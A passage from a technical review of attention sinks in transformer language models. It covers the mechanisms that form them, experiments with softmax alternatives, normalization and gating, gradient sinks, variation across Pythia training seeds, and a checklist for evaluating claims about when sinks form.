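- The model has no normalization and runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel.
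- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, unlike Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients.

The theorem also doesn't prove that a sink must form. When the logit and the value vector can both change, the model has a perfect solution at every value of *a*, including 0, because the start token's value vector only has to cancel what the other tokens contribute. The trained models still ended with large logits. The assumption of identical character counts may explain the difference, because one fixed vector cannot cancel contributions that vary from sequence to sequence, while a large logit suppresses them all.

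In the one-layer transformer trained with Adam, the logit grew roughly as the logarithm of the step count from step 1,000 to step 10,000. It then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000, which the formula doesn't predict. A logarithmic stretch in a language model's curve, like the one in OLMo-7B, is therefore weak evidence for this particular formula.

Guo and colleagues expect the same loop in language models under two weaker conditions. The model must be able to predict well without the head in some contexts, and the other tokens' value vectors must be needed in different contexts, so that training cannot shrink them all.

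### Replacing softmax and Adam

If softmax drives the loop by forcing the weights to add up to 1, removing that constraint should prevent the sink. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU, which sets negative logits to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a head can give every token zero attention. The one-layer model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps. The start token's logit did not grow, and its value vector did not shrink.

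Residual peaks appeared with three layers but not with one or two, and under Adam the start token's residual norm grew linearly with the number of training steps. When the researchers trained the three-layer model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the sink remained but the peak disappeared. ReLU attention also eliminated the peak. The optimizers probably produce different results because SGD takes smaller steps as gradients shrink, while Adam rescales gradients so that a small but consistent one keeps moving the weights at a nearly constant rate.

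In a trained model with a peak, zeroing the first layer's output removed the peak, the sink and the value drain. The SGD result shows that a sink can also form without a peak. A trained model's sink can therefore depend on a large activation even though sinks don't need one to form.

### Retraining small language models

Gu and colleagues tested many more factors in real language models. Their standard model used the Llama 2 design, with 10 layers, eight heads per layer and about 60 million weights outside the embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, on a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the final sink rate was 18.2%.

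| Change to the standard model | Sink rate, first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight decay 0.1) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| No weight decay | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |
| No position encoding | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Extra key with a value of zero | 0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights need not add up to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights rescaled to add up to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |

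The loss matters when comparing these runs. For example, the run with a weight decay of 5.0 has no sinks, but it has also learned far less than the others.

**Optimization and data.** Lowering the learning rate made the sinks form later and weaker, even when the researchers trained for more steps to compensate. Two published models may therefore form sinks at different token counts only because their learning rates differ. Changing only the batch size had no effect. When the researchers kept the number of steps fixed but cut the training data far enough, the sinks disappeared. They say overfitting was not the cause.

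The training data also influenced where the sink formed. When the researchers replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.0%. With two random tokens at the start, the sink moved to the second token, which had a sink rate of 14.1%, compared with 2.0% for the first. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, that token became the sink.

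The ordinary training loss covers every token except the first. When Gu and colleagues also excluded the next few tokens from the loss and let them attend to one another, the sink formed among the excluded tokens, but not always on the first. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens did not create a new sink at the start of each window, and small windows prevented sinks altogether.

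**Attention.** The sigmoid models convert each logit into an attention weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks disappeared when the weights were not required to add up to 1 and returned when the researchers rescaled them to do so. This is strong evidence that the fixed total matters more than the exponential function in softmax. Sigmoid attention also reduced the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5% in a model with 1 billion parameters. That model had no massive activations, and its loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax.

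The extra key gives the most direct test of mutual reinforcement. Gu and colleagues added a learned key to each head that every token could attend to, with a fixed value vector of zero. It replaced the first token as the sink, with a sink rate of 73.3%. They then made the fixed value longer in a series of new models:

| Length of the extra key's value | Sink rate, extra key | Sink rate, first token |
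|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

Because the researchers set the value, these models show that a small value increases attention and a large one reduces it. They don't show whether attention in turn shrinks the value, which is the other half of the loop.

### How normalization links large activations to sinks

Mutual reinforcement concerns attention and values, and the role of massive activations is less clear. Sun and colleagues traced a path from massive activations to sinks in fully trained Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block multiplies two projections of its input, so when a token's vector points in a particular direction, a few entries of the output grow with the square of the alignment. Nearly every token points that way when it comes first, and in the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary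 produced massive activations in that position.

After RMSNorm, the few huge entries dominate, so these tokens have almost the same vector. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant across texts, and a head can learn queries that match it.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues likewise trace the start of massive activations to one layer, where RMSNorm and the feed-forward block both amplify the first token. Sinks appear in the next layer. This ordering is by depth in the network, not by training time.

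Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks require this path by training Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. In the table, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
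| DynamicTanh, which limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Attention gate that depends on the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate with fixed settings | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Three changes to normalization greatly reduced the massive activations but left the sinks largely intact or made them stronger. Massive activations are therefore one way to form a sink, and models without them form sinks another way. This agrees with the toy model result, in which the sink remained under SGD.

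Results from the two gated models support the idea of dormant heads. A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. If that factor depends on the current token, the gate can switch the head off directly, and the sinks almost disappear. The sinks remain with a fixed gate, which can't do this. These results help explain why a model would use a sink, while mutual reinforcement explains how the sink becomes stronger.

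Sun and colleagues also found that head size, which the toy model does not include, affects the sink rate. When they reduced each head from 128 dimensions to eight, the sink rate fell to 4.1%. They suggest that a small head lacks room to separate the sink's key from the others. The reduction also raised perplexity to 11.3, but smaller heads still had lower sink rates when the researchers kept total capacity constant. A model with 512 heads of eight dimensions had a sink rate of 11.0% and a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 52.1% and 10.1 for one with 16 heads of 256 dimensions.

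Training only on later positions also lowered the sink rate. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sinks help heads ignore distant tokens and focus on nearby ones. Under mutual reinforcement, sinks should also form at late positions whenever a head has nothing to add. Any test on texts shorter than 1,024 tokens would cover only positions where these models never learned to predict, so the low rate needs confirmation on longer texts.

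### Gradient sinks

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue that massive activations are a response to sinks rather than their cause. During training, gradients travel backwards along the paths that information takes forwards. The gradient for a token's value vector is the sum of the gradients at every token that attends to it, each multiplied by the attention weight. If 60 later tokens have the same gradient and each gives the first token a weight of 0.9, the first token's value vector receives 54 times that gradient. A token that gets a weight of 0.001 from each receives 0.06 times that gradient. Chen and Yao call the resulting concentration a gradient sink.

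They trained Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. At each checkpoint, they ran a forward and backward pass and recorded the gradients for queries, keys and values. Value gradients had a tall spike at the first token, and key gradients had a smaller one. The query gradient there was exactly zero because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is.

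A long residual vector reduces this pressure because RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by the vector's length. A vector 100 times longer therefore receives about a hundredth of the gradient. In the trained models, the gradient shrank almost exactly in proportion to the vector's length. Outside the first layer, the first token's gradient was about the same size before and after passing back through an attention block, despite the spike inside the block.

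To test whether this pressure causes massive activations, Chen and Yao trained models with a modification called V-scale. It multiplies each value vector *v* by

‖*v*‖² / (‖*v*‖² + *C*)

where *C* is a learned constant for each head. A value vector with a squared length of 100*C* keeps 99% of its length, and one with a squared length of 0.01*C* keeps 1%. Sink tokens already have small values, so V-scale mainly shrinks theirs, along with the gradients that pass back through them. At both sizes the sinks remained, and in several layers they became slightly stronger. The first token's residual vector and feed-forward outputs became clearly shorter, and the loss was slightly lower than in the unmodified models.

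The result fits the hypothesis but has another possible explanation. V-scale also changes the forward pass by making it easy to shrink a value vector. If a model normally uses a massive activation to steer the sink token towards a direction that produces a small value vector, it would need that activation less with V-scale. A modification that reduced the gradients without changing the forward pass would distinguish between the two explanations.

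Two other experiments are hard to explain with gradient pressure alone. With SGD, the toy model kept its sink, which should still have concentrated gradients, but no residual peak formed. In the 7B model trained only on later positions, the sink rate fell to 13.0% while the largest activation increased tenfold. Weaker sinks should have reduced the pressure and led to smaller activations, unless the sinks were still strong at the positions used in training.

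Gradient sinks are easier to reconcile with the other half of mutual reinforcement, the shrinking of the sink's value vector, because a concentrated gradient on that vector gives training a strong means of doing so. Guo and colleagues conclude from zeroing a layer that the peak in the residual stream contributes to the sink. Chen and Yao object that such interventions change a vector's direction as well as its length. RMSNorm discards the length, so the change in direction could be what breaks the sink.

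### Why the first token becomes the sink

Mutual reinforcement would work with any token that every other token can attend to. Guo and colleagues say only that the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, favours the first token. Peng and colleagues describe how a model can distinguish the first token without a special embedding. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later tokens average several value vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel.

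They model this with value vectors of length 1 that share a common component of size *α* and otherwise point in random directions. The expected squared length of the attention output is

*α*² + (1 − *α*²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)

For the first token the sum is 1, so the length is 1. For a token that attends equally to 64 tokens, the sum is 1/64, so the length is about 0.51 if *α* is 0.5. Real models show the same pattern with a smaller difference. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. Feed-forward blocks then amplify the difference, and within two layers the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text.

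Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but just lengthening its vector did not.

The position-zero circuit can therefore start the mutual reinforcement, but it can't be the only starting point. In the runs by Gu and colleagues, the sink moved to the second token when the first two were random, even though the first was still the only token that attended only to itself.

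Peng and colleagues interpret RMSNorm differently. They use nearly the same calculation as Chen and Yao to show that a long vector changes direction less when training disturbs it. They think this keeps the sink's key stable for the heads that rely on it. Relief from gradient pressure and a stable reference point could both favour long vectors, and existing experiments do not separate these effects.

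Peng and colleagues also tested how a start token affects the timing. They trained models with about 1.4 billion weights, half of them with a start token in front of every text. At 20 billion tokens, the sink rate was 36.3% with the start token and 10.3% without it. By 100 billion tokens, the rates were 76.6% and 79.9%. Their explanation is that the model always has to make the same prediction after a start token and learns it quickly, while an ordinary first word requires a different prediction each time, which keeps interfering with the sink. They did not measure this interference directly. The delay matters for dating sink formation in Pythia and OLMo because neither has a start token.

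### Whether sinks help a model

Peng and colleagues argue that forming the first-token sink earlier improves training. They tested two ways to encourage this. Force-sink masking reserves 16 of the residual stream's 2,048 entries for the first token and the rest for all other tokens. The second method, a modified loss, leaves out the prediction made at the start token. They compared both methods with gated attention and with a standard model enlarged to match the gate's extra weights. Scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the figures for 100 billion tokens also average the last three checkpoints.

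| Model | Sink rate, 20 billion tokens | Score, 20 billion tokens | Score, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54% | 52.3 | 61.6 |
| Force-sink masking | 71% | 54.6 | 61.3 |
| Modified loss | 51% | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6 | 61.6 |

At 20 billion tokens, force-sink masking improved the score by 2.3 points. Gated attention improved it by as much with almost no sinks, and the modified loss also improved it while slightly lowering the sink rate. Results for the standard model at two other learning rates are further evidence against a simple link between sink rate and score. It scored 53.4 with a sink rate of 68%, and 54.0 with a sink rate of 33%.

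The advantage had mostly disappeared by 100 billion tokens. Widening the reserved part of the stream to 32 entries raised the average to 61.7, but the standard model's score varied by 0.5 points across its last three checkpoints. All the modified models did better on a sixth benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Each model had only one run, so the experiment supports a possible early benefit from force-sink masking more than a general benefit from sinks.

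In many of Sun and colleagues' runs, poor settings lowered the sink rate, which they describe as a good indicator of healthy optimization. But some of their models are exceptions. Training without learning rate decay raised the sink rate from 46.0% to 56.8% and worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7. Replacing the feed-forward block with an older design raised the sink rate to 69.3% without changing perplexity. The model with a token-dependent gate performed as well as the standard model, although its sink rate was only a tenth as high.

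Weakening sinks can also help a model that has finished training. Shi and colleagues masked the entries of the attention input that RMSNorm amplifies most, in layers after the one where massive activations begin. On a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this partly weakened the sinks and raised the average over five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9 without further training. They conclude that sinks have a function and that models do better with weaker sinks than with none. The mask also changes the attention input in other ways, so the gain might not come from the weaker sinks.

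These results and those from the gated models suggest that a model benefits from being able to switch a head off, and that a sink is one way to do it. A gated model can do without sinks, but a softmax model with no gate may need them.

*Learning Less Is More* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the case for early sinks. It reports that attention in the upper half of a model can become concentrated too soon, before the lower layers have developed stable features for it to use. In a GPT-style model with 270 million weights, the researchers cut the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key matrices to a quarter of its normal value. They restored it once the lower layers had begun attending to earlier copies of the current token, or after 12% of training at the latest.

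Over three pairs of runs, the change improved perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30. The slowed models needed 13% fewer tokens to reach the standard models' final loss. The lower layers learned to find earlier copies as quickly as they did without the change. Halving the learning rate for the whole model instead raised perplexity to 31.42, so the gain did not come from slower training in general.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the models relied on these matrices by setting them to zero at several checkpoints. The standard model already depended on its upper attention patterns at 3% of training, when zeroing the matrices raised its perplexity by 82.3, compared with only 0.35 for the slowed model. At the end of training, the increases were 146.1 for the standard model and 17.4 for the slowed one.

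The harm from early concentration depended strongly on the feed-forward design. Slowing the upper layers improved perplexity by only 0.02 in a Llama-style model, whose feed-forward blocks multiply two projections. Putting such blocks into the GPT-style model reduced the benefit from 0.59 to 0.11 in a matched pair of runs. These blocks wrote smaller vectors into the residual stream early in training, so the upper layers had less unstable material to attend to. Peng and colleagues used the same kind of block, so early concentration should have done little harm to their models.

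The two studies also measured different things. Zhu and colleagues tracked the entropy of attention, which is low whenever a head concentrates on a few tokens, whether it attends to the first token or to an irrelevant word. A dormant head that attends to the first token does little harm if that token's value is small, whereas a head that attends to an irrelevant word copies the wrong information into the residual stream. Measuring attention to the first token separately at the 3% checkpoint would show whether slowing the upper layers had delayed their sinks or only their premature matches between words.

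## Checking whether a pattern holds beyond one training run

Xu's formation dates come from three models, each trained once. Pythia 1B has 154 public checkpoints, but they all share the same starting weights and data order. If those random choices delayed the model's attention sinks, measuring more checkpoints would not reveal that the delay was due to chance.

### What a second run adds

Suppose a finished model's average sink strength varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between late saves of one run with a standard deviation of 0.05. If these variations are independent, the average of 154 saves from one run estimates the typical result of the training recipe with a standard error of √(0.10² + 0.05²/154), or 0.100. The average of two saves, one from each of two runs, has a standard error of √((0.10² + 0.05²)/2), or 0.079.

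A second run can also refute a claim that seemed well supported by the first. In Pythia 410M, the same three entries dominate the first token's residual vector in about the last 140 checkpoints. But McClendon and colleagues compared three seeds of this model and found that the runs shared none of their top three entries. The number of dominant entries and the layer where they first appear also varied between seeds.

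Agreement between a few runs is weak evidence that a pattern is common. If a pattern appears in all *n* runs examined, the 95% lower confidence limit for the share of all such runs that have it is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 22% for two runs, 37% for three and 74% for ten.

### PolyPythias

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia models. They used nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), so each size now has ten runs, including the original. Every run has the usual 154 checkpoints, which makes about 7,000 new ones.

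The seed sets both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed produces different sequences as well as a different order. The release also has six 160M runs that change only one of the two seeds, three for the data and three for the weights. These could show whether a head's position depends more on the starting weights or on the data.

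Models of the same size trained with different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, but they often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect the early peak occurs because all the models start by choosing the same wrong answers.

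**Representations.** They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal vectors. Probe scores began to rise around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off near step 10,000, with similar curves across seeds. The directions the probes relied on changed fastest between those steps and more slowly afterwards, roughly in line with the learning rate. All the runs used the same learning-rate schedule, so their agreement cannot show whether the timing would be the same under a different one.

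For each checkpoint, the researchers calculated 14 statistics of the weights and biases, such as their norms and singular values. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Most runs passed through the states in order. The table gives the average step at which each transition happened, in thousands of steps, and how much it varied across seeds. It leaves out two outlier runs at 410M.

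| Size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The results for the four smaller sizes support the conclusion that training is highly consistent, but those for the 410M model do not, because its first three transitions varied by more than 20,000 steps even among the eight normal runs. The researchers do not explain this variation. Their text also places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts the table.

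The two outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They were the only runs that had loss spikes and the only ones that returned to an earlier parameter state. Both entered the third state too soon and never made the usual move to the fourth. These deviations appeared long before their accuracy fell.

The accuracy test can miss a pair of outliers. If eight of ten runs have the same score and the other two fall equally far below it, those two are at most two standard deviations from the average, however low they score, because they inflate the standard deviation. Measuring distance from the median would avoid this. The parameter states were also of little use as an early warning, since predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

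If a fifth of all runs go wrong, as happened here at 410M, a study with three seeds has about an even chance of including only normal runs.

### Claims about a named head and claims about a phase

Van der Wal and colleagues note that step 1,000 is close to when earlier studies saw induction heads form, but they did not measure attention. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used their runs to track previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14M to 410M. Each head's score was its average attention to the preceding token in English stories.

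In models of every size, strong previous-token attention appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000. Curves from two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The position of the heads varied much more. In the 14M model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. The timing is less exact than the correlations suggest, because Trott measured only 16 checkpoints, most of them in the first 1,000 steps.

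In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same contrast using all 154 checkpoints of nine 14M seeds. They studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In every seed, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In the original 14M run, removing the two main heads made the model's representations of these words match human judgements less well. They did not repeat that test on the other seeds, so they replicated the attention pattern and its timing but not its effect.

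A claim about a named head, such as L4H4 in Pythia 1B, applies only to one run because the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Layer numbers have a meaning across runs, but the layer where a behavior appears can vary. A claim about a phase can apply more widely if the phase appears across several seeds and the researchers report how much its timing varied.

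Yao and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in all ten 410M runs. The leading heads changed during training in every run, so the handover is repeatable, although the heads involved differ between runs. The two runs that were exceptions in their feed-forward neuron results had loss spikes, so they must be seeds 3 and 4.

The starting weights alone may not determine where a circuit forms. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three runs began with the same random weights outside the embeddings but differed in their embeddings, data order and tokenizer. Out of 144 heads, they had no previous-token or induction heads in common. When the shared weights came from a model that had already learned an induction circuit from English, the sets of induction heads overlapped almost completely.

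### Matching heads across runs

To compare individual heads, researchers first need to find their counterparts. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 GPT-style designs, with 50 runs of each smaller design and five of each 12-layer one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Record a head's attention weights on a set of prompts.
2. Calculate their cosine similarity with the weights of every head in the same layer of another run, averaged over the prompts.
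3. Keep the highest similarity.
4. Repeat this for the other runs and average the results.

Middle layers were generally the least stable. In one 8-layer design, the average score was close to 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam with a different form of weight decay, made heads in deeper models more alike across runs. The residual stream was more consistent than the heads writing to it.

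These scores need a baseline because even unrelated heads have some similarity. On a prompt of *n* tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly and one that always attends to the preceding token (or to itself at the first position) have a cosine similarity of √((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*), which is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, and this effect could explain some of that fall. Two sink heads would also match closely even if they behaved differently on other texts.

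### A comparison of three models that fails

Xu says that comparing Pythia with OLMo isolates the effect of data, and comparing OLMo with OLMoE isolates the effect of architecture. The second comparison requires OLMo and OLMoE to have the same training data, and Xu says both used DCLM, a filtered collection of web text.

However, Ai2's model card lists version 1.7 of Dolma, Ai2's own collection, as the training data for OLMo 1B (July 2024). Xu's description fits OLMoE better, which was trained mostly on DCLM text, with code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia added. OLMo and OLMoE therefore differ in both data and architecture.

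This removes the basis for three of Xu's conclusions:

- *A mixture-of-experts design makes sinks spread more gradually and leaves fewer of them.* The data could explain either difference. The second is also smaller than Xu states, since the final shares of 80.9% and 75.8% are about five percentage points apart, not ten.
- *DCLM produces a sharper rise in sinks than the Pile.* The model with the sharp rise was not trained on DCLM. Replacing "DCLM" with "Dolma" would not rescue the claim, because Pythia and OLMo differ in much more than their data.
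- *Induction heads form well before sinks in models trained on DCLM.* Only OLMo shows a clear order, so there is no evidence here of a pattern specific to DCLM.

Xu also writes that sinks first appeared later in Pythia than in the other two models, but the tables show them by 6.3 billion tokens in Pythia and not until 117 billion in OLMo.

The observations about individual models still hold, whatever the training data was called. Induction heads formed before sinks in OLMo, early induction heads were lost in Pythia and OLMoE, and sink heads stayed sinks. Xu acknowledges that these results come from particular runs and that runs with other seeds might use different heads.

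The observation that layers 0 and 1 have no sinks also holds, but there is another reason to doubt Xu's view that this is a property of the architecture. Peng and colleagues report an average sink rate of 90.3% across all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and 91.5% when the first two are excluded. The rate in those two layers is therefore (16 × 90.3 − 14 × 91.5) / 2, or about 82%. The same calculation gives approximately zero when there is no start token. Pythia and OLMo have no start token, which could explain why their first layers have no sinks.

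Even with matching data, chance could explain a difference between models if each is trained only once. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention going to the sink in a standard softmax model ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across three seeds, a larger gap than any between the architectures tested. In a control without one of the training objectives, the three seeds ranged only from 0.046 to 0.051. Variation between seeds can therefore depend on the training task, so a spread measured in one setting may not apply to another.

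### What else differs between public suites

Data and the use of experts are only two of the differences between these models:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Mostly DCLM |
| Total tokens | 300 billion | 3.05 trillion | 5.12 trillion |
| Tokens per step | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Context length | 2,048 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
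| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Normalization | LayerNorm with learned scale and shift | LayerNorm without them | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward block | Parallel with attention | After attention | After attention, with experts |

**Learning rate.** Sun and colleagues changed only the peak learning rate of their 7B model. The sink rate was 46.0% at 0.0003, 51.5% at 0.0006 and 39.2% at 0.0012, although perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2. At 0.000075, the sink rate fell to 18.6%, but perplexity also worsened to 11.8. Suites differ in warm-up length and decay shape as well as peak learning rate.

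*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits a formula for the token count at which induction heads emerge, based on batch size and context length. The formula worked for three seeds at each of six combinations of these settings, and the emergence points varied little between seeds. Models from two suites with different batch sizes could therefore form induction heads at different token counts, even with the same data and architecture.

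**Model size.** Models with similar parameter counts can still have attention heads of different widths. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have residual vectors of the same width, but Pythia has half as many heads per layer, so each is twice as wide. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, varying only the head width changed the sink rate.

**Tokenizer.** The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. Twenty billion tokens contain about 15.4 billion words at 1.30 tokens per word, but about 17.4 billion at 1.15. This matters little for the three models above, whose tokenizers are closely related, but OLMo 2 uses one with a vocabulary about twice as large.

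### Aligning runs by step, tokens or fraction of training

The choice of time axis can reverse the apparent order of events in different models. The table gives the first measured checkpoint at which each model reached one of Xu's milestones.

| Milestone | Step | Tokens | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: a tenth of heads are sinks | 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| OLMo: three induction heads | 11,000 | 23 billion | 0.8% |
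| OLMo: half of heads are sinks | 126,000 | 264 billion | 8.7% |
| OLMoE: half of heads are sinks | 100,000 | 419 billion | 8.2% |

Pythia's sinks appear before OLMo's induction heads when measured in steps or tokens, but after them when measured as a share of total training. The order changes because Pythia's training was about a tenth as long as OLMo's, so an event at a given token count falls at a larger share of the run. If Pythia's training had continued to 3 trillion tokens with the same early checkpoints, its sinks would have appeared at 0.2% of training instead of 2.1%.

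The order in which two models reach a milestone can also depend on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. OLMoE reaches the half-sinks milestone before OLMo by steps but after it by tokens, because each OLMoE step covers twice as much text. Neither order is certain, because the ranges overlap in both units. OLMoE passed the milestone between steps 25,000 and 100,000, and OLMo between steps 56,000 and 126,000.

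Share of training is useful mainly for changes tied to a learning-rate schedule that scales with run length. For a single model trained with a constant batch size, all three axes are proportional, so events appear in the same order on each.

### A checklist for formation claims

1. How many separate training runs did the researchers examine, and how many formed the mechanism?
2. What is the formation interval in each run, and is the difference between two dates larger than those intervals?
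3. Does the claim concern a particular head, a layer or a time? A head number from one run should not appear in a general claim.
4. Did the researchers test the mechanism's effect on predictions, or only its attention pattern?
5. If the claim compares models, what differs besides the proposed cause? The developers' own documentation should confirm the dataset and training settings.
6. Does the order hold by steps, tokens and share of training?
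7. Could a shared learning-rate schedule explain why the runs agree?
8. Do the researchers report outlier runs along with the typical ones, and explain how they identified them?
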